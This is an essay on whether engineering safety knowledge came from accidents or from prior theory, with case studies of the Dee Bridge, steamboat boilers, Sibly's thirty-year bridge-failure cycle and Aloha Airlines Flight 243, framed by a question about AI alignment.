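# Whether safety knowledge in engineering came from accidents or from prior theory

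## What counts as learning safety from an accident

Engineers know that metal can crack after years of loads too small to break it at once, that a boiler needs a valve to release steam when the pressure gets too high, and that a ship needs lifeboats even if its designer believes it cannot sink. Engineers, historians and sociologists disagree about where this knowledge came from. Engineers usually say it came from accidents. According to *Failure Literacy in Structural Engineering*, the history of practice in many engineering disciplines is largely a story of failures, "both imminent and actual", and of the changes to designs and standards that followed.

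Henry Petroski, an engineering professor at Duke University, wrote in a well-known 1985 passage that the lessons of colossal disasters can advance engineering knowledge more than all the world's successful machines and structures (quoted in Novel Investor's notes on his book, *To Engineer is Human*). The British sociologist Barry Turner found instead that people had failed to act on warnings before the disasters he studied in the 1970s, so the knowledge already existed and the accidents forced people to use it. John Downer argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) that some accidents happen because a well-founded engineering belief proves false, and that nobody could have predicted them.

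The answer matters most to a field that must avoid even one disaster. If safety knowledge has come mainly from accidents, such a field cannot rely on its main source. AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, may be such a field. Eliezer Yudkowsky raises this worry about artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), while Jan Leike of the AI company Anthropic argues, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that safeguards can evolve step by step with the models.

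### Four kinds of safety knowledge

Safety knowledge is what engineers know about how a thing can fail and how to prevent it. For metal fatigue, the cracking of metal under repeated load, this includes the physical mechanism, in which small cracks form and grow as the load comes on and off. It also includes the design rule or margin. Most ferrous metals do not fatigue below a certain stress, as Downer explains, but the aluminium alloys in aircraft have no such clear limit. A designer can therefore keep a steel part under the threshold but must plan for an aluminium one to crack eventually. A third kind of safety knowledge is the test or inspection method. By 2010 inspectors could find cracks as small as 0.04 inch, about a millimetre, but no smaller. The fourth is organisational practice, such as who counts the flights, who reads the inspection report and who has the authority to ground the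 aircraft.

Builders can use a safety margin long before anyone understands the mechanism of failure. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) suggests that people have probably always added extra strength to their houses and tools, though numerical safety factors seem to date only from the second half of the nineteenth century. A factor of safety is the strength of a structure divided by the greatest load its designers expect, so a bridge with a factor of 2 should carry twice that load. Standard accounts of structural mechanics give five reasons for having one: loads may be higher than foreseen, materials may be worse, the theory of the failure may be imperfect, people make errors, and there may be unknown ways of failing. A builder who doubles the thickness of a beam therefore gains some protection even against dangers that neither science nor accidents have revealed. This knowledge is crude but useful,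 and it is hard to credit to either accidents or prior theory.

Philosophers of engineering usually divide the subject differently. Schmidt (2008), in *What Structural Engineers Know*, sets out the scheme of the aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti, who distinguished fundamental design concepts, criteria and specifications, theoretical tools, quantitative data (including factors of safety), practical considerations, and the procedures and judgement needed to carry a design through. Vincenti concentrated on design and left out production and maintenance, which limits the scheme's use in a study of safety because poor maintenance can make a sound aircraft dangerous. Stacey, Eckert and colleagues argued in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (2025) that methods also need their own category. One of their examples is failure modes and effects analysis, a procedure for judging how likely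 and how severe each possible failure of a design would be. A firm can master this procedure and still not know about a particular imminent danger.

Although Vincenti's list omits organisational practice, there is a case for treating it separately. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the literature and put procedural safeguards in their own group, alongside inherently safe design, safety reserves and designs that fail safely.

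### Discovery, spread and application

"We learned that from an accident" can mean that someone discovered a danger, that knowledge of the danger spread to the people who design, inspect and run the system, or that those people applied the knowledge by changing a drawing, a schedule or a rule. An accident can cause any one of these without contributing to the other two.

An accident can reveal a hazard, spread existing knowledge of it, or lead people to act on that knowledge, and a local newspaper would probably describe all three as lessons learned. Suppose a chemist reports in a polymer science journal that a certain plastic turns brittle after long contact with a de-icing fluid. Ski-lift makers use the same plastic to line the clamps that hold each chair to the cable, and operators spray the clamps with the same fluid every winter, but nobody in the ski-lift business reads the journal.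 Eight years later a clamp slips, a chair falls and two skiers break their legs. The investigators find the chemist's article within a week, and the trade association sends a bulletin to every manufacturer and operator. The accident has spread knowledge that already existed, though without the chemist's work the investigators would have discovered the problem themselves. Most operators read the bulletin but put off replacing the liners because of the cost, until a second chair falls and the regulator orders the work. The second accident only causes operators to apply what they already knew.

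Studies of real organisations find that learning stops at similar points. Linda Drupsteen-Sint (2014), in *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents*, observes that "learning from incidents" often refers only to identifying lessons. She divides learning into five phases: acquiring information, investigating, planning changes, making them, and evaluating the result. In a survey and three case studies, she and her colleagues found the bottlenecks mainly in planning and evaluation, and concluded that many organisations do not use most of their analysts' findings effectively. Cedergren (2013), in *Implementing recommendations from accident investigations*, likewise treats the investigation as only one element of learning. This work concerns learning after an accident, often within a single firm. Spreading lessons through a profession is a further difficulty.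 ESReDA, a European safety and reliability association, therefore discusses learning between organisations, and learning by society through regulations and standards, as separate levels in its guidelines, *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015).

Knowledge can also be in print for decades without reaching the people who need it. Julie Mark Cohen, a forensic structural engineer, describes a case in *Recurring Structural Failures* (STRUCTURE magazine, 2018). In the early 2000s a marine project used galvanised rods of a hard, high-strength steel, which fractured soon after installation. Since 1974 a published standard had warned that galvanised steel with a tensile strength above about 150,000 pounds per square inch could suffer hydrogen embrittlement, a loss of toughness caused by hydrogen. The designers had not recognised that the warning applied to them. Cohen drew the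 case from a sealed legal matter and disguised the participants, so outsiders cannot check it. She also mentions US Army research from the early 1960s on galvanising another very strong steel, while complaining that unclassified government documents "just sat on bookshelves".

People sometimes fail to use safety knowledge even after it has spread. After the 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery, an independent panel made recommendations that closely resembled advice already widely available, according to an analysis by Andrew Hopkins that Drupsteen-Sint cites. Petroski (1995) described a similar pattern in bridge building in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*. He wrote that case histories of failures had always been part of the engineering literature, but that engineers appear to have heeded them least during long periods of rapid change, such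 as the one between the 1840s and the 1930s.

The distinction matters for a field that has had no disasters. If accidents mainly force people to apply what they already know, a regulator, an insurer or a stubborn chief engineer might be able to do the same. But such pressure will not help if engineers first learn of dangers through accidents, because nobody yet knows what precautions to demand.

### Between theory and disaster

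Sources of safety knowledge range from prior theory to disaster. Prior theory here means any account of a danger, from science, calculation or experiment, that existed before the accident. Near the theoretical end, engineers test samples of material in a laboratory and build scale models. Further along, in a test to destruction, they load a full-size part until it breaks. Next comes service experience, the mostly harmless problems that appear in use, such as worn bearings, hairline cracks or a pump that trips twice a month. Near misses, which could have become accidents but did not, are closest to the disaster end.

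The slogan "engineers learn from failure" is ambiguous because "failure" may refer to a deliberate test to destruction as well as an accident. The "imminent" failures in *Failure Literacy* also include those that somebody averted. Evidence that engineers learn from failures therefore does not alone show that disasters are necessary for learning.

Many ways of gaining engineering knowledge fall between learning from accidents and applying prior theory. Vincenti listed seven activities that generate such knowledge, which Stacey and colleagues give as transfer from science, invention, theoretical research, experimental research, design practice, production and direct trial. Accidents are not listed separately, though a direct trial can end in one. In *Engineering Laboratory Experiments*, Sjoerd Zwart (2022) sorted the experiments in more than 250 technical projects into eight types. Hypothesis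 testing is only one of the types. Engineers also test designs and software, measure variables they need, and use trial and error.

Engineers learn from everyday practice as well as from science and accidents. *The Nature of Technological Knowledge* recounts Vincenti's finding that science contributes very little to what engineers know and that designing itself generates knowledge. Diane Bailey and Julie Gainsburg of Stanford University studied three fairly small structural engineering firms in the San Francisco Bay area. By Schmidt's summary, they classed more than 70 per cent of the knowledge in use there as generated in practice and the rest as historically established. Three firms are a small sample, and the figure covers every sort of knowledge, from building codes to dealing with architects. Nor should that 70 per cent be counted as learning from accidents, since an engineer who finds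 out on the job that a certain connection is awkward to weld has learned from experience without an accident.

It is harder to say whether learning from a near miss counts as learning from an accident. Drupsteen-Sint quotes the view that accidents and near misses have the same set of causes, and that which of them occurs depends only on whether some defence or recovery is present. If that is right, investigators could learn from a near miss much of what they would learn from the accident, and near misses are thought to be more common. But somebody has to notice and report them, and people do not report them all.

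### Four questions for judging a case

To decide what engineers learned from a particular accident, it helps to check whether anyone had described the failure mechanism beforehand. A dated paper, standard or test report can settle this if it describes that specific danger. A general remark that a new material may behave unexpectedly is not enough, because it does not describe how the material later cracked.

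A failure mechanism can be on record and still be unknown to the people writing the specification, as happened with the galvanised rods. Evidence of what designers knew is usually poorer than evidence of what was on record, because people seldom write down what they have not read, and after an accident they have reason to be careful about what they admit to having known.

A useful account of what an accident added to safety knowledge specifies the kind of knowledge and whether the accident helped people discover, spread or apply it. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia from the EU's workplace safety agency, gives the example of a defective valve that causes an incident. If the firm fits a working valve of the same model, it has repaired the plant but added almost nothing to what anyone knows. If it chooses a more appropriate type of valve, it has changed its design. If it also improves its equipment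 audits and arranges to re-evaluate them regularly, it has changed its inspection methods and organisational practice.

The hardest question to answer is whether a test would have shown the same thing, because it concerns something that did not happen. Once investigators know the cause, they can easily describe an experiment that would have exposed it. Tests have to simplify, as Downer points out, and engineers must judge in advance which features of the world to leave out. It is fairer to ask whether engineers at the time had the means to run the test and a reason to include the condition that mattered.

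An accident fits Downer's account if nobody had described its mechanism and no reasonable test would have exposed it. If the designers knew about the mechanism and did nothing to prevent it, the accident fits Turner's account instead. For a field in which a disaster would be unacceptable, the most interesting case is a danger that nobody had described but that a feasible test would have revealed, because engineers did learn of it from the accident but could have discovered it by testing.

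The ski-lift liners are harder to classify. A chemist had already described the failure mechanism, but the designers did not know about it, and the first accident spread the knowledge. A manufacturer could also have discovered the problem by soaking a liner in de-icing fluid for long enough, but only if it had thought to ask what the operators were spraying on the clamps.

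## The view that engineers learn safety from failures

Henry Petroski is the best-known defender of the view that engineers learn safety from failures. His argument is more careful than this summary suggests, and he spends much of it explaining why engineers learn so little from success.

### A design as a hypothesis

Petroski treats a design as a hypothesis. An engineer who designs a bridge predicts that it will withstand every train, flood and gale it meets. According to Novel Investor's notes on *To Engineer is Human*, the engineer then tries to prove the prediction false, changes any part that fails and tests again, until nobody can imagine another way for the bridge to fall. Some chance of failure always remains, because people cannot check for a danger they have not thought of.

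A structure's survival does little to confirm the hypothesis that its design is safe. In a 2012 lecture at Northwestern University, Petroski asked his audience to imagine that the Titanic had missed its iceberg. Every safe crossing would have strengthened the belief that it was unsinkable without making the ship any safer.

No one can tell by looking at a standing bridge how close it is to falling. If one bridge could carry five times the weight of its heaviest train and another only a tenth more than that weight, passengers would notice no difference. INSDAG, an Indian steel institute, quotes an older writer who complained that people cannot tell whether a structure that stands is well designed or wastefully strong. The writer added that those responsible for a failure naturally try to keep it quiet, which is not difficult when nobody has died.

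Engineers don't keep building the same bridge, because clients want longer and cheaper spans, and a type of bridge that has never fallen seems to have strength to spare. In *Design as Obviating Failure*, Petroski reconstructs how bridge designers must have reasoned about the work of John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge. They would have concluded that his bridges, having stood up to everything for so many years, were stronger than they needed to be. So each designer made the next bridge a little longer or lighter. When one fell, the profession learned that the limit lay between that bridge and the last one that had stood.

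The margin that designers trim may have been protecting the structure. Roebling made the Brooklyn Bridge six times as strong as it needed to be, according to a review of Petroski's *To Forgive Design* in the London Review of Books. After his death, his son found that a supplier had put substandard wire into the cables, and left it there because the factor of safety had only dropped to five. A bridge designed with a factor of 1.5 would have had much less margin to absorb a supplier's dishonesty.

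Engineers can also learn by anticipating failures. Petroski describes design as "anticipating and obviating failure", and Alex Groce, a computer scientist who reviewed his books, points to a chapter title, "Success is foreseeing failure". In this account, the designer lists the ways a bridge could collapse and shapes it to prevent each of them. Roebling did this in 1841, when he published an account of suspension bridges that the wind had wrecked. His railway suspension bridge at Niagara opened in 1855, although most bridge designers of the time believed that nobody could make a long suspension bridge stiff enough for locomotives. He had learned by reading about other people's failures.

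Petroski's claim is strongest for designs that go beyond earlier ones. He accepts that copying a success works well enough if the new structure and its surroundings are nearly the same as the old ones. But, as Today in Science History quotes him, "we cannot learn enough from successes to go beyond the state of the art". Whether engineers need real failures to go further therefore depends on how well they can imagine failures that have not yet happened.

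### The Dee Bridge

Petroski's favourite example of designers going too far is the railway bridge that Robert Stephenson built over the River Dee at Chester in 1846. Its main girders were cast iron, which resists squeezing well but cracks easily when stretched. A load on a beam squeezes the top and stretches the bottom, so a cast-iron beam is weakest along its lower edge. Foundries could not reliably cast beams longer than about 35 feet, so for longer spans engineers bolted several castings end to end and held them together with lengthwise rods of wrought iron, which resists stretching much better.

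Railway engineers had used such girders since about 1830. According to *Why Things Break* (Petroski, 2007), their good record led designers to build longer and longer spans with lower and lower factors of safety. Stephenson had first planned five arches on heavy stone piers, but engineers doubted that the riverbed could support them, so he switched to three girder spans of 98 feet each. *Design Complacency* (Velez, 2013), a student case study from Pennsylvania State University, reports that these were nearly 10 feet longer than the longest existing spans of the type. The cast iron alone had a factor of safety of about 1.5. Stephenson expected the wrought-iron rods to raise it, but he could not calculate by how much.

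The girders at Chester were only ten feet longer than earlier ones, but they also carried their load differently from the girders in the tests. Stephenson's formula for the strength of a girder came from tests on much shorter ones with the load at the centre, and the foundry had tested the Chester girders with the load placed evenly. In the bridge, the timbers under the track rested on the inner lower edge of each girder, so every train twisted the girder as well as bending it.

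The government inspector who passed the bridge in 1846 disliked this form of construction. Petroski (American Scientist, 2004) quotes the engineer James Sutherland's finding that the inspector "virtually admitted" to approving the bridge because so many apparently successful ones already existed. This is a clear example of treating past success as evidence of safety.

There were warnings. Before the bridge opened, workers found cracks in one girder. Stephenson blamed a bad casting and replaced the section. Painters later saw the girders sag under passing trains, and one of them measured a drop of five and a half inches with his ruler. Stephenson and his staff do not seem to have known that the sag was so large.

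On 24 May 1847 six trains crossed the bridge safely. That afternoon Stephenson had workmen spread five inches of broken stone over the track bed to stop cinders from setting fire to the timbers. The stone added about 18 tons. The next train was on the last span when its driver felt the bridge sinking and opened the throttle. The engine reached the far side, but the carriages fell into the river and five people died.

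Captain John Simmons of the Royal Engineers and the civil engineer James Walker investigated for the railway commissioners. They found that the wrought-iron rods went slack as the girders bent, and so gave little of the support Stephenson had counted on. They also concluded that heavy, repeated loads weaken cast-iron girders. Stephenson argued that a derailed vehicle had struck the girder sideways, but eyewitnesses contradicted him, and the inquest jury rejected his explanation. The jury called cast iron "so brittle and treacherous a metal" that no such bridge was safe for fast trains, warned that a hundred or so similar bridges might be unsafe, and asked the government for an inquiry. A royal commission then tested full-size girders and reported in 1849 that repeated loading did weaken them.

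Engineers still disagree about what broke the girder. The added stone is an obvious possible cause, although heavier trains had crossed before without trouble. Many modern accounts, including one from UNC Charlotte, favour a form of buckling in which the rods squeezed the top of the girder until it bowed sideways and twisted. Peter Lewis and Colin Gagg have argued instead for metal fatigue. They made a scale model of the girder in transparent plastic, bent one lower edge as the timbers would have done, and viewed it in polarised light, which makes stress visible. The stress was concentrated at the sharp corners of a decorative moulding, where they think a crack grew with each passing train. The experiment shows that the moulding was a weak point but cannot show that a crack began there, and parts of the broken girder were lost in the river.

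The dispute matters less to Petroski's argument than it might seem to, because the failure gave engineers a design rule even though they did not agree on the mechanism. The jury condemned the whole type of bridge within weeks, on the basis of one collapse, and more than 150 years of argument about the cause have not reversed its verdict. Stephenson avoided the trussed girder in his next big bridges and used wrought iron wherever the structure would be in tension. But older cast-iron bridges stayed in use. One collapsed under a goods train in Warwickshire in 1861, killing two railwaymen, and another broke under an express in south London in 1891.

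### Steam boilers

Steam boilers support this view more strongly than the Dee Bridge does, because engineers built them in large numbers for decades before anyone could explain why they burst. James Watt kept his engines at low pressure and thought high-pressure steam too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in Britain and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines, which were lighter for the same power. In 1803 one of Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich, with fatal results. He responded by fitting a second safety valve out of the attendant's reach and a lead plug that would melt if the boiler overheated.

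Safety devices did not end boiler explosions. Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, argued in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1994) that engine building had advanced faster than the understanding of boilers, and that the devices worked less well than hoped partly because their inventors were guessing at what caused the explosions.

The American record is worse, because steamboats carried high-pressure boilers directly beneath or beside their passengers. John Burke reports in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) that steamboat explosions killed more than two thousand people between 1816 and 1848. Engineers had several theories about the cause. One was that water touching red-hot iron gave off hydrogen, which exploded. Another was that pumping cold water into an overheated boiler produced a sudden burst of steam. If either was right, a stronger boiler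 or a better valve might not help much.

In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for promoting the mechanical arts, set up a committee to find out why boilers exploded, and the US Treasury paid for its experiments. Burke regards this as the federal government's first grant for technological research. The committee watched water boil in a small boiler with glass windows, tried out valves and plugs, measured the strength of boiler plate at different temperatures, and deliberately burst metal vessels. It found no support for the hydrogen theory, but it did find that a steady rise in pressure could burst a boiler violently without hydrogen or a sudden shock. Its 1836 report came with a draft law.

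Congress passed a weak law in 1838, after further explosions. It required inspections but did not define what a sound boiler was or who was fit to inspect one. Congress passed a stronger law only in 1852, after several more disasters. This law limited the working pressure, required engineers to hold licences, created a proper inspection service, and made owners test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Because water hardly compresses, a boiler that fails such a test leaks or splits without exploding. Burke reports that deaths from steamboat explosions fell in the following years.

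The 1852 law applied to passenger steamboats but not to factory boilers. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts issued detailed boiler rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed the first edition of its boiler code in 1914. Other states could then adopt one set of rules for materials, plate thickness and construction.

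The boiler explosions support Petroski in that practice did run ahead of science. Nobody in 1810 could have written the 1914 code, and without the deaths the Treasury would probably not have paid for the research. But engineers did not learn the causes from the explosions themselves. They had watched boilers burst for a generation and still believed in the hydrogen theory. Controlled experiments had settled much of the question of what caused the explosions by 1836. Most deaths on American steamboats between then and 1852 were due to slow legislation.

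### A failure every thirty years

Bridge engineers have tried to make the idea that success breeds failure more predictive. Around 1970, the British structural engineer Alfred Pugsley suggested that a project's proneness to accidents could be judged from its circumstances as well as its calculations. The warning signs he listed included new materials, an unfamiliar type of structure, an inexperienced team, limited research, and financial or political pressure. Engineers have come to call these conditions, taken together, the design climate.

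Paul Sibly applied the idea to the history of bridges in a 1977 doctoral thesis at the University of London. Petroski's 1994 chapter *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* lists Sibly's signs of a dangerous climate: spans get longer, structures get more slender, designers trust their analysis more, or factors of safety fall. Usually more than one happens at once. These signs are useful because people can observe them before anything collapses.

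Sibly and his adviser, A. C. Walker, published their findings in the same year. According to *The 30 year failure cycle* (Brady, 2013), they examined 143 accidents and identified a handful of well-established bridge types that had each ended in a famous collapse. The designers had followed the accepted method, but the bridges fell because of the "unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", when something that hardly mattered in the early, small examples became decisive in the large ones.

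Simple geometry shows how this can happen. If a builder doubles every dimension of a beam, its weight rises eightfold but its cross-sectional area only fourfold, and the stress from its own weight doubles. A designer who had built only short beams could have ignored that stress without any of them failing from it. Wind and buckling can likewise stay negligible through a long series of successful bridges and then become the main danger.

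The collapses were also evenly spaced.

| Year | Bridge | Type | What gave way | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | trussed cast-iron girder | a girder | – |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | truss on iron piers | bracing of the piers, in a gale | 32 |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | steel cantilever | members in compression | 28 |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | suspension | the deck, in wind | 33 |
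| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | steel box girder | thin plates, by buckling | 30 |

The average gap is a little under 31 years, about the time it takes one generation of engineers to replace another. Sibly and Walker speculated about a "communication gap" between generations. The engineers who introduce a new type of bridge know why they made it so heavy or so stiff. Their successors inherit the method without the reasons and forget where it stops being valid, until one of them extends it "once too often". After the collapse, the profession turns to another type, designs it cautiously from first principles, and the cycle starts again. One custom that might interrupt this cycle is the ring Canadian engineers have worn on the working hand since the 1920s as a reminder of what their mistakes can do. According to legend, the first rings came from the wreck of the Quebec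 Bridge.

### Does the cycle hold up?

Brady notes that Sibly and Walker offered their point about timing only as "a point for discussion". Petroski has taken it more seriously. The regularity is impressive at first sight. If the first and last dates stay fixed and the three between them fall at random, all four gaps will be between 28 and 33 years only about once in 4,000 tries.

That calculation wrongly assumes that the five dates were the only ones available. Edouard Elskes, a Swiss bridge engineer, listed 42 collapses of iron bridges between 1852 and 1893, or about one a year. *A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland* (Duckenfield, 2016) gives the breakdown. Foundations failed in 8 cases, and impacts or other unusual events caused 4. Another 10 bridges fell during construction or dismantling, and 9 during load tests. The remaining 11 could not carry their load, and Elskes saw no other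 cause. Even if only those 11 resemble the failures that interested Sibly, they came about once every four years. With so many to choose from, finding a few at even intervals is much less surprising.

The selection also leaves out some deadly accidents. A railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, collapsed in 1876 and killed about 92 people, more than died in the Tay Bridge collapse three years later. Sibly and Walker could answer that they were interested only in accepted designs that someone had pushed too far, whatever the death toll. But the Tay Bridge, which they include, seems more like a case of poor work than of a good method stretched too far. It was the longest bridge in the world because it had so many spans, none of them unusually long for the time. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for very little wind, and one of the three members of the court of inquiry called the bridge "badly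 designed, badly constructed and badly maintained".

The explanation that new generations of engineers forget old lessons also has a problem, because it fits only one of the five cases well. Trussed cast-iron girders had been carrying trains for only about 17 years when the Dee Bridge fell, and many of the engineers who first used them were still working. The Quebec Bridge collapsed 17 years after the opening of the Forth Bridge in Scotland, which had made large cantilevers fashionable. The case that fits is suspension bridges, since their designers in the 1930s had dropped precautions that Roebling thought essential in the 1850s.

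Petroski made a forecast, which is a fairer test than a pattern found afterwards. In 1993 he suggested that there might be a major bridge failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from a tower directly to the deck. Designers had once thought this type suitable for spans up to about 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s they were approaching 3,000. The cables had also begun to vibrate in unexpected ways, often when it rained. Judged by Sibly's signs, conditions favored a failure.

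By 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had suffered a catastrophic collapse, but engineers had learned from the ones whose cables vibrated. They tied cables together, added spiral ridges to break up the trickles of rainwater that they blamed for the movement, and fitted dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers. At the Dong Ting Lake Bridge in China, cables swung from side to side by as much as four feet until engineers installed dampers. Petroski worries, perhaps rightly, that such repairs make designers too confident that they can fix any problem later, even though nobody fully understands the aerodynamics.

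When the expected collapse did not happen, Petroski replied that the failure had come in a different type of bridge. The Passerelle Solferino, a footbridge in Paris, swayed on its opening day in 1999 and closed at once. London's Millennium Bridge closed for the same reason three days after it opened in June 2000. People push sideways a little as they walk, at half the rate of their footsteps, and designers had always ignored this because it made no difference to ordinary footbridges. The rate of these pushes was close to the rate at which the two long, light bridges naturally swayed. Once the deck began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more.

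The two footbridges that wobbled show a small factor becoming a large one as well as any case in Sibly's series, but they only weakly confirm Petroski's forecast. He had predicted a dramatic failure, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, whereas these bridges were of other types and nobody died. The I-35W motorway bridge in Minneapolis did collapse, in 2007. Petroski excludes it because the fault was undersized connecting plates and involved no new type of behaviour, while Velez counts it as part of the chain. The cycle is difficult to refute if a wobble can count and a fatal collapse can be left out. Petroski has said that the next test will come around 2030, again with cable-stayed bridges as a likely candidate. Defining beforehand what would count as a failure would make that test more informative.

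Sibly and Walker's claim about scale holds up better than their claim about dates. Joachim Scheer, a German engineer, collected more than 500 cases of bridge failure and concluded that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any of them. He found that designers had often not considered that the failure could happen, and that in some cases a seemingly unimportant change in size or slenderness had turned a secondary factor into a major one. Scheer's collection was far larger than Petroski's, and his conclusion does not depend on failures following a thirty-year cycle.

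### New to science, or only to the designers?

Petroski's account explains well why respected engineers, following accepted methods, sometimes build things that fall down, and why a single collapse can change a profession's habits so quickly. *West Gate Bridge collapse* (Brady, 2016), for example, describes how the box-girder failures around 1970 led to new design rules and guidance on workmanship. In an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), Petroski goes further and argues that failures will continue whatever happens to theory, because overconfidence is part of human nature. He also cites Pugsley's view that a world without structural failures would be wasting resources on excessive caution. That may be a reasonable attitude to bridges, where a collapse is terrible but local and engineers can rebuild.

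The account is less clear about who was ignorant before the failure. Bridgeforum's *Bridge Failure Database* gives the cause of the Dee collapse as "Limited knowledge", which is probably fair if the girder buckled, but if it cracked through fatigue, some of the relevant knowledge already existed. Four years earlier, the Scottish engineer William Rankine had presented a paper to the Institution of Civil Engineers on the breaking of railway axles. He warned against abrupt changes of shape in loaded metal and recommended gradual ones, though it would have taken some imagination to apply this advice to a decorative moulding on a bridge. The collapse of a Manchester mill about a year before the bridge was a more direct warning. According to Velez, the mill had a similar combination of cast-iron girders and wrought-iron bars, and there too the bars failed to strengthen the girders.

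The same doubt applies to the Tay Bridge. Lewis has examined enlarged photographs of the wreckage and thinks that fatigue broke many of the iron lugs that held the bracing to the columns. The German engineer August Wöhler had published work on fatigue in railway axles by 1867, twelve years before the collapse, but according to the Open University's course material on the disaster, the inquiry did not discuss fatigue. If Lewis is right, engineers learned from the collapse to allow for stronger winds and to pay more attention to detail, but learned nothing about fatigue, which had helped to cause it.

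The footbridge cases are less open to dispute. In 1975 a crowd of protesters made the Auckland Harbour Bridge in New Zealand sway sideways, and in 1987 the Golden Gate Bridge did the same when pedestrians filled it during a closure to cars for its fiftieth anniversary. Footbridge designers generally regarded both events as peculiar to road bridges. Before the Passerelle Solferino opened, its builders had 150 people dance on it to a rhythm chosen to reveal unwanted movement, but it still swayed on its first day.

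## The view that some accidents could not have been predicted

The builders of the Passerelle Solferino had tested it for unwanted movement and still missed the danger. The sociologist John Downer thinks engineers can miss a danger even when they have done nothing wrong. He uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident that results from a well-founded but false belief.

### Well-founded beliefs that are false

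*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) uses the US Federal Aviation Administration's test of whether a jet engine can swallow a bird to show how hard it is to decide what a test should include. Testers run the engine at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. They avoid thawed birds, which have lost moisture, but experts still disagree about which species to use, how many birds to fire, and how fast. Further tests might settle some of these questions, but each would involve its own choices about what to include. Philosophers sometimes call this the problem of relevance.

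Downer draws on the philosopher David Bloor's idea that a true belief and a false one can look the same to those who hold them. The evidence for both may be equally good until the aircraft has flown for twenty years. Turner asked why people ignore warnings, but Downer argues that in such a case nothing marks the relevant facts as warnings until the accident has happened.

Downer accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, result from organisational errors that somebody could have corrected. He thinks even the best technical opinions contain some uncertainty, but he doesn't think all technical opinions are equally good.

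### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer's main example is an accident on a Boeing 737 flying from Hilo to Honolulu on 28 April 1988 with 95 people aboard. At 24,000 feet, about 18 feet of the upper cabin tore away. The rush of air swept out a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, whose body was never found, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The crew could still control the aircraft and landed it on Maui.

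The cabin skin was made of aluminium panels 0.036 inch thick, less than a millimetre. Where two panels met along the length of the fuselage, the upper one overlapped the lower by about three inches, and Boeing joined them with glue and three rows of rivets. The glue, not the rivets, was supposed to carry the load when the cabin was pressurised. According to Hashmi, in *Revisiting Aloha Airline Flight 243*, this saved weight and money compared with riveting thicker panels.

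The glue came on a cloth tape that workers had to keep on dry ice until shortly before they needed it. Water condensed on the tape if they applied it too cold, and the glue began to set if it was warm for too long. Some joints therefore came out weak, with no pattern to show which ones. Moisture got into the gaps and corroded the metal, which forced the panels further apart in a process engineers call disbonding.

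Once the glue failed, the rivets had to carry the load. The rivet heads sat flush with the surface in cone-shaped holes, which Boeing had cut through the whole thickness of the upper panel. This left a knife edge at the bottom of each hole, where stress concentrated every time the crew pressurised the cabin. Small cracks started at one hole after another along the same row, a condition called multiple site damage.

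Boeing had planned for a tear in the skin. Reinforcing strips called tear straps ran around the fuselage every ten inches. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, so that a flap of skin would open and let the air out without endangering the aircraft. The designers allowed for a tear up to 40 inches long because they expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade flying through the cabin wall. To check the design, they drove two large guillotine blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as intended.

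A strap can stop a single crack running through sound metal. On Flight 243, the metal ahead of the crack was probably already cracked at hole after hole, and the small cracks joined into one longer than 40 inches. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the FAA, adds that some of the straps may also have come unglued.

Boeing had also tested for fatigue. It pressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the 75,000 flights a 737 was designed to make, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, more than it was designed for but far fewer than the test section had survived. Those flights averaged about 24 minutes, and Hashmi notes that on many of them the cabin never reached full pressure. The NTSB thought good glue was probably the reason the test section had not cracked. The section was also new and stood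 in a dry building, whereas the Aloha aircraft had spent 19 years in warm, salty air. Boeing's engineers had assumed that the number of pressurisations was what mattered and had left out age, salt and bad glue.

Nobody recovered the part of the cabin that fell into the Pacific, so the investigators had to infer from the condition of the rest of the aircraft where the failure began. The engineer Matt Austin later proposed a different sequence, in which Lansing's body blocked the first opening and the resulting surge of pressure tore off the roof. Downer thinks this "fluid hammer" theory would complicate his argument but not undermine it.

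### What Boeing, the FAA and the airline knew

The official investigation, reported in the NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, found that the probable cause of the accident was the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect significant disbonding and fatigue damage. It did not conclude that the accident was unpredictable.

The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a later review of the accident, describes many warnings going back to 1970, when airlines first reported corrosion in the glued joints. Boeing told operators to seal the joints, but this only partly worked. In 1972 it stopped gluing joints this way. From the 292nd aircraft on, it made them thicker so that the rivets could carry the load, but the Aloha aircraft was the 152nd. In 1974 Boeing advised operators to look for fatigue cracks as well as corrosion, and warned that flying for long with disbonded joints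 would produce such cracks, although nobody had yet seen one in service.

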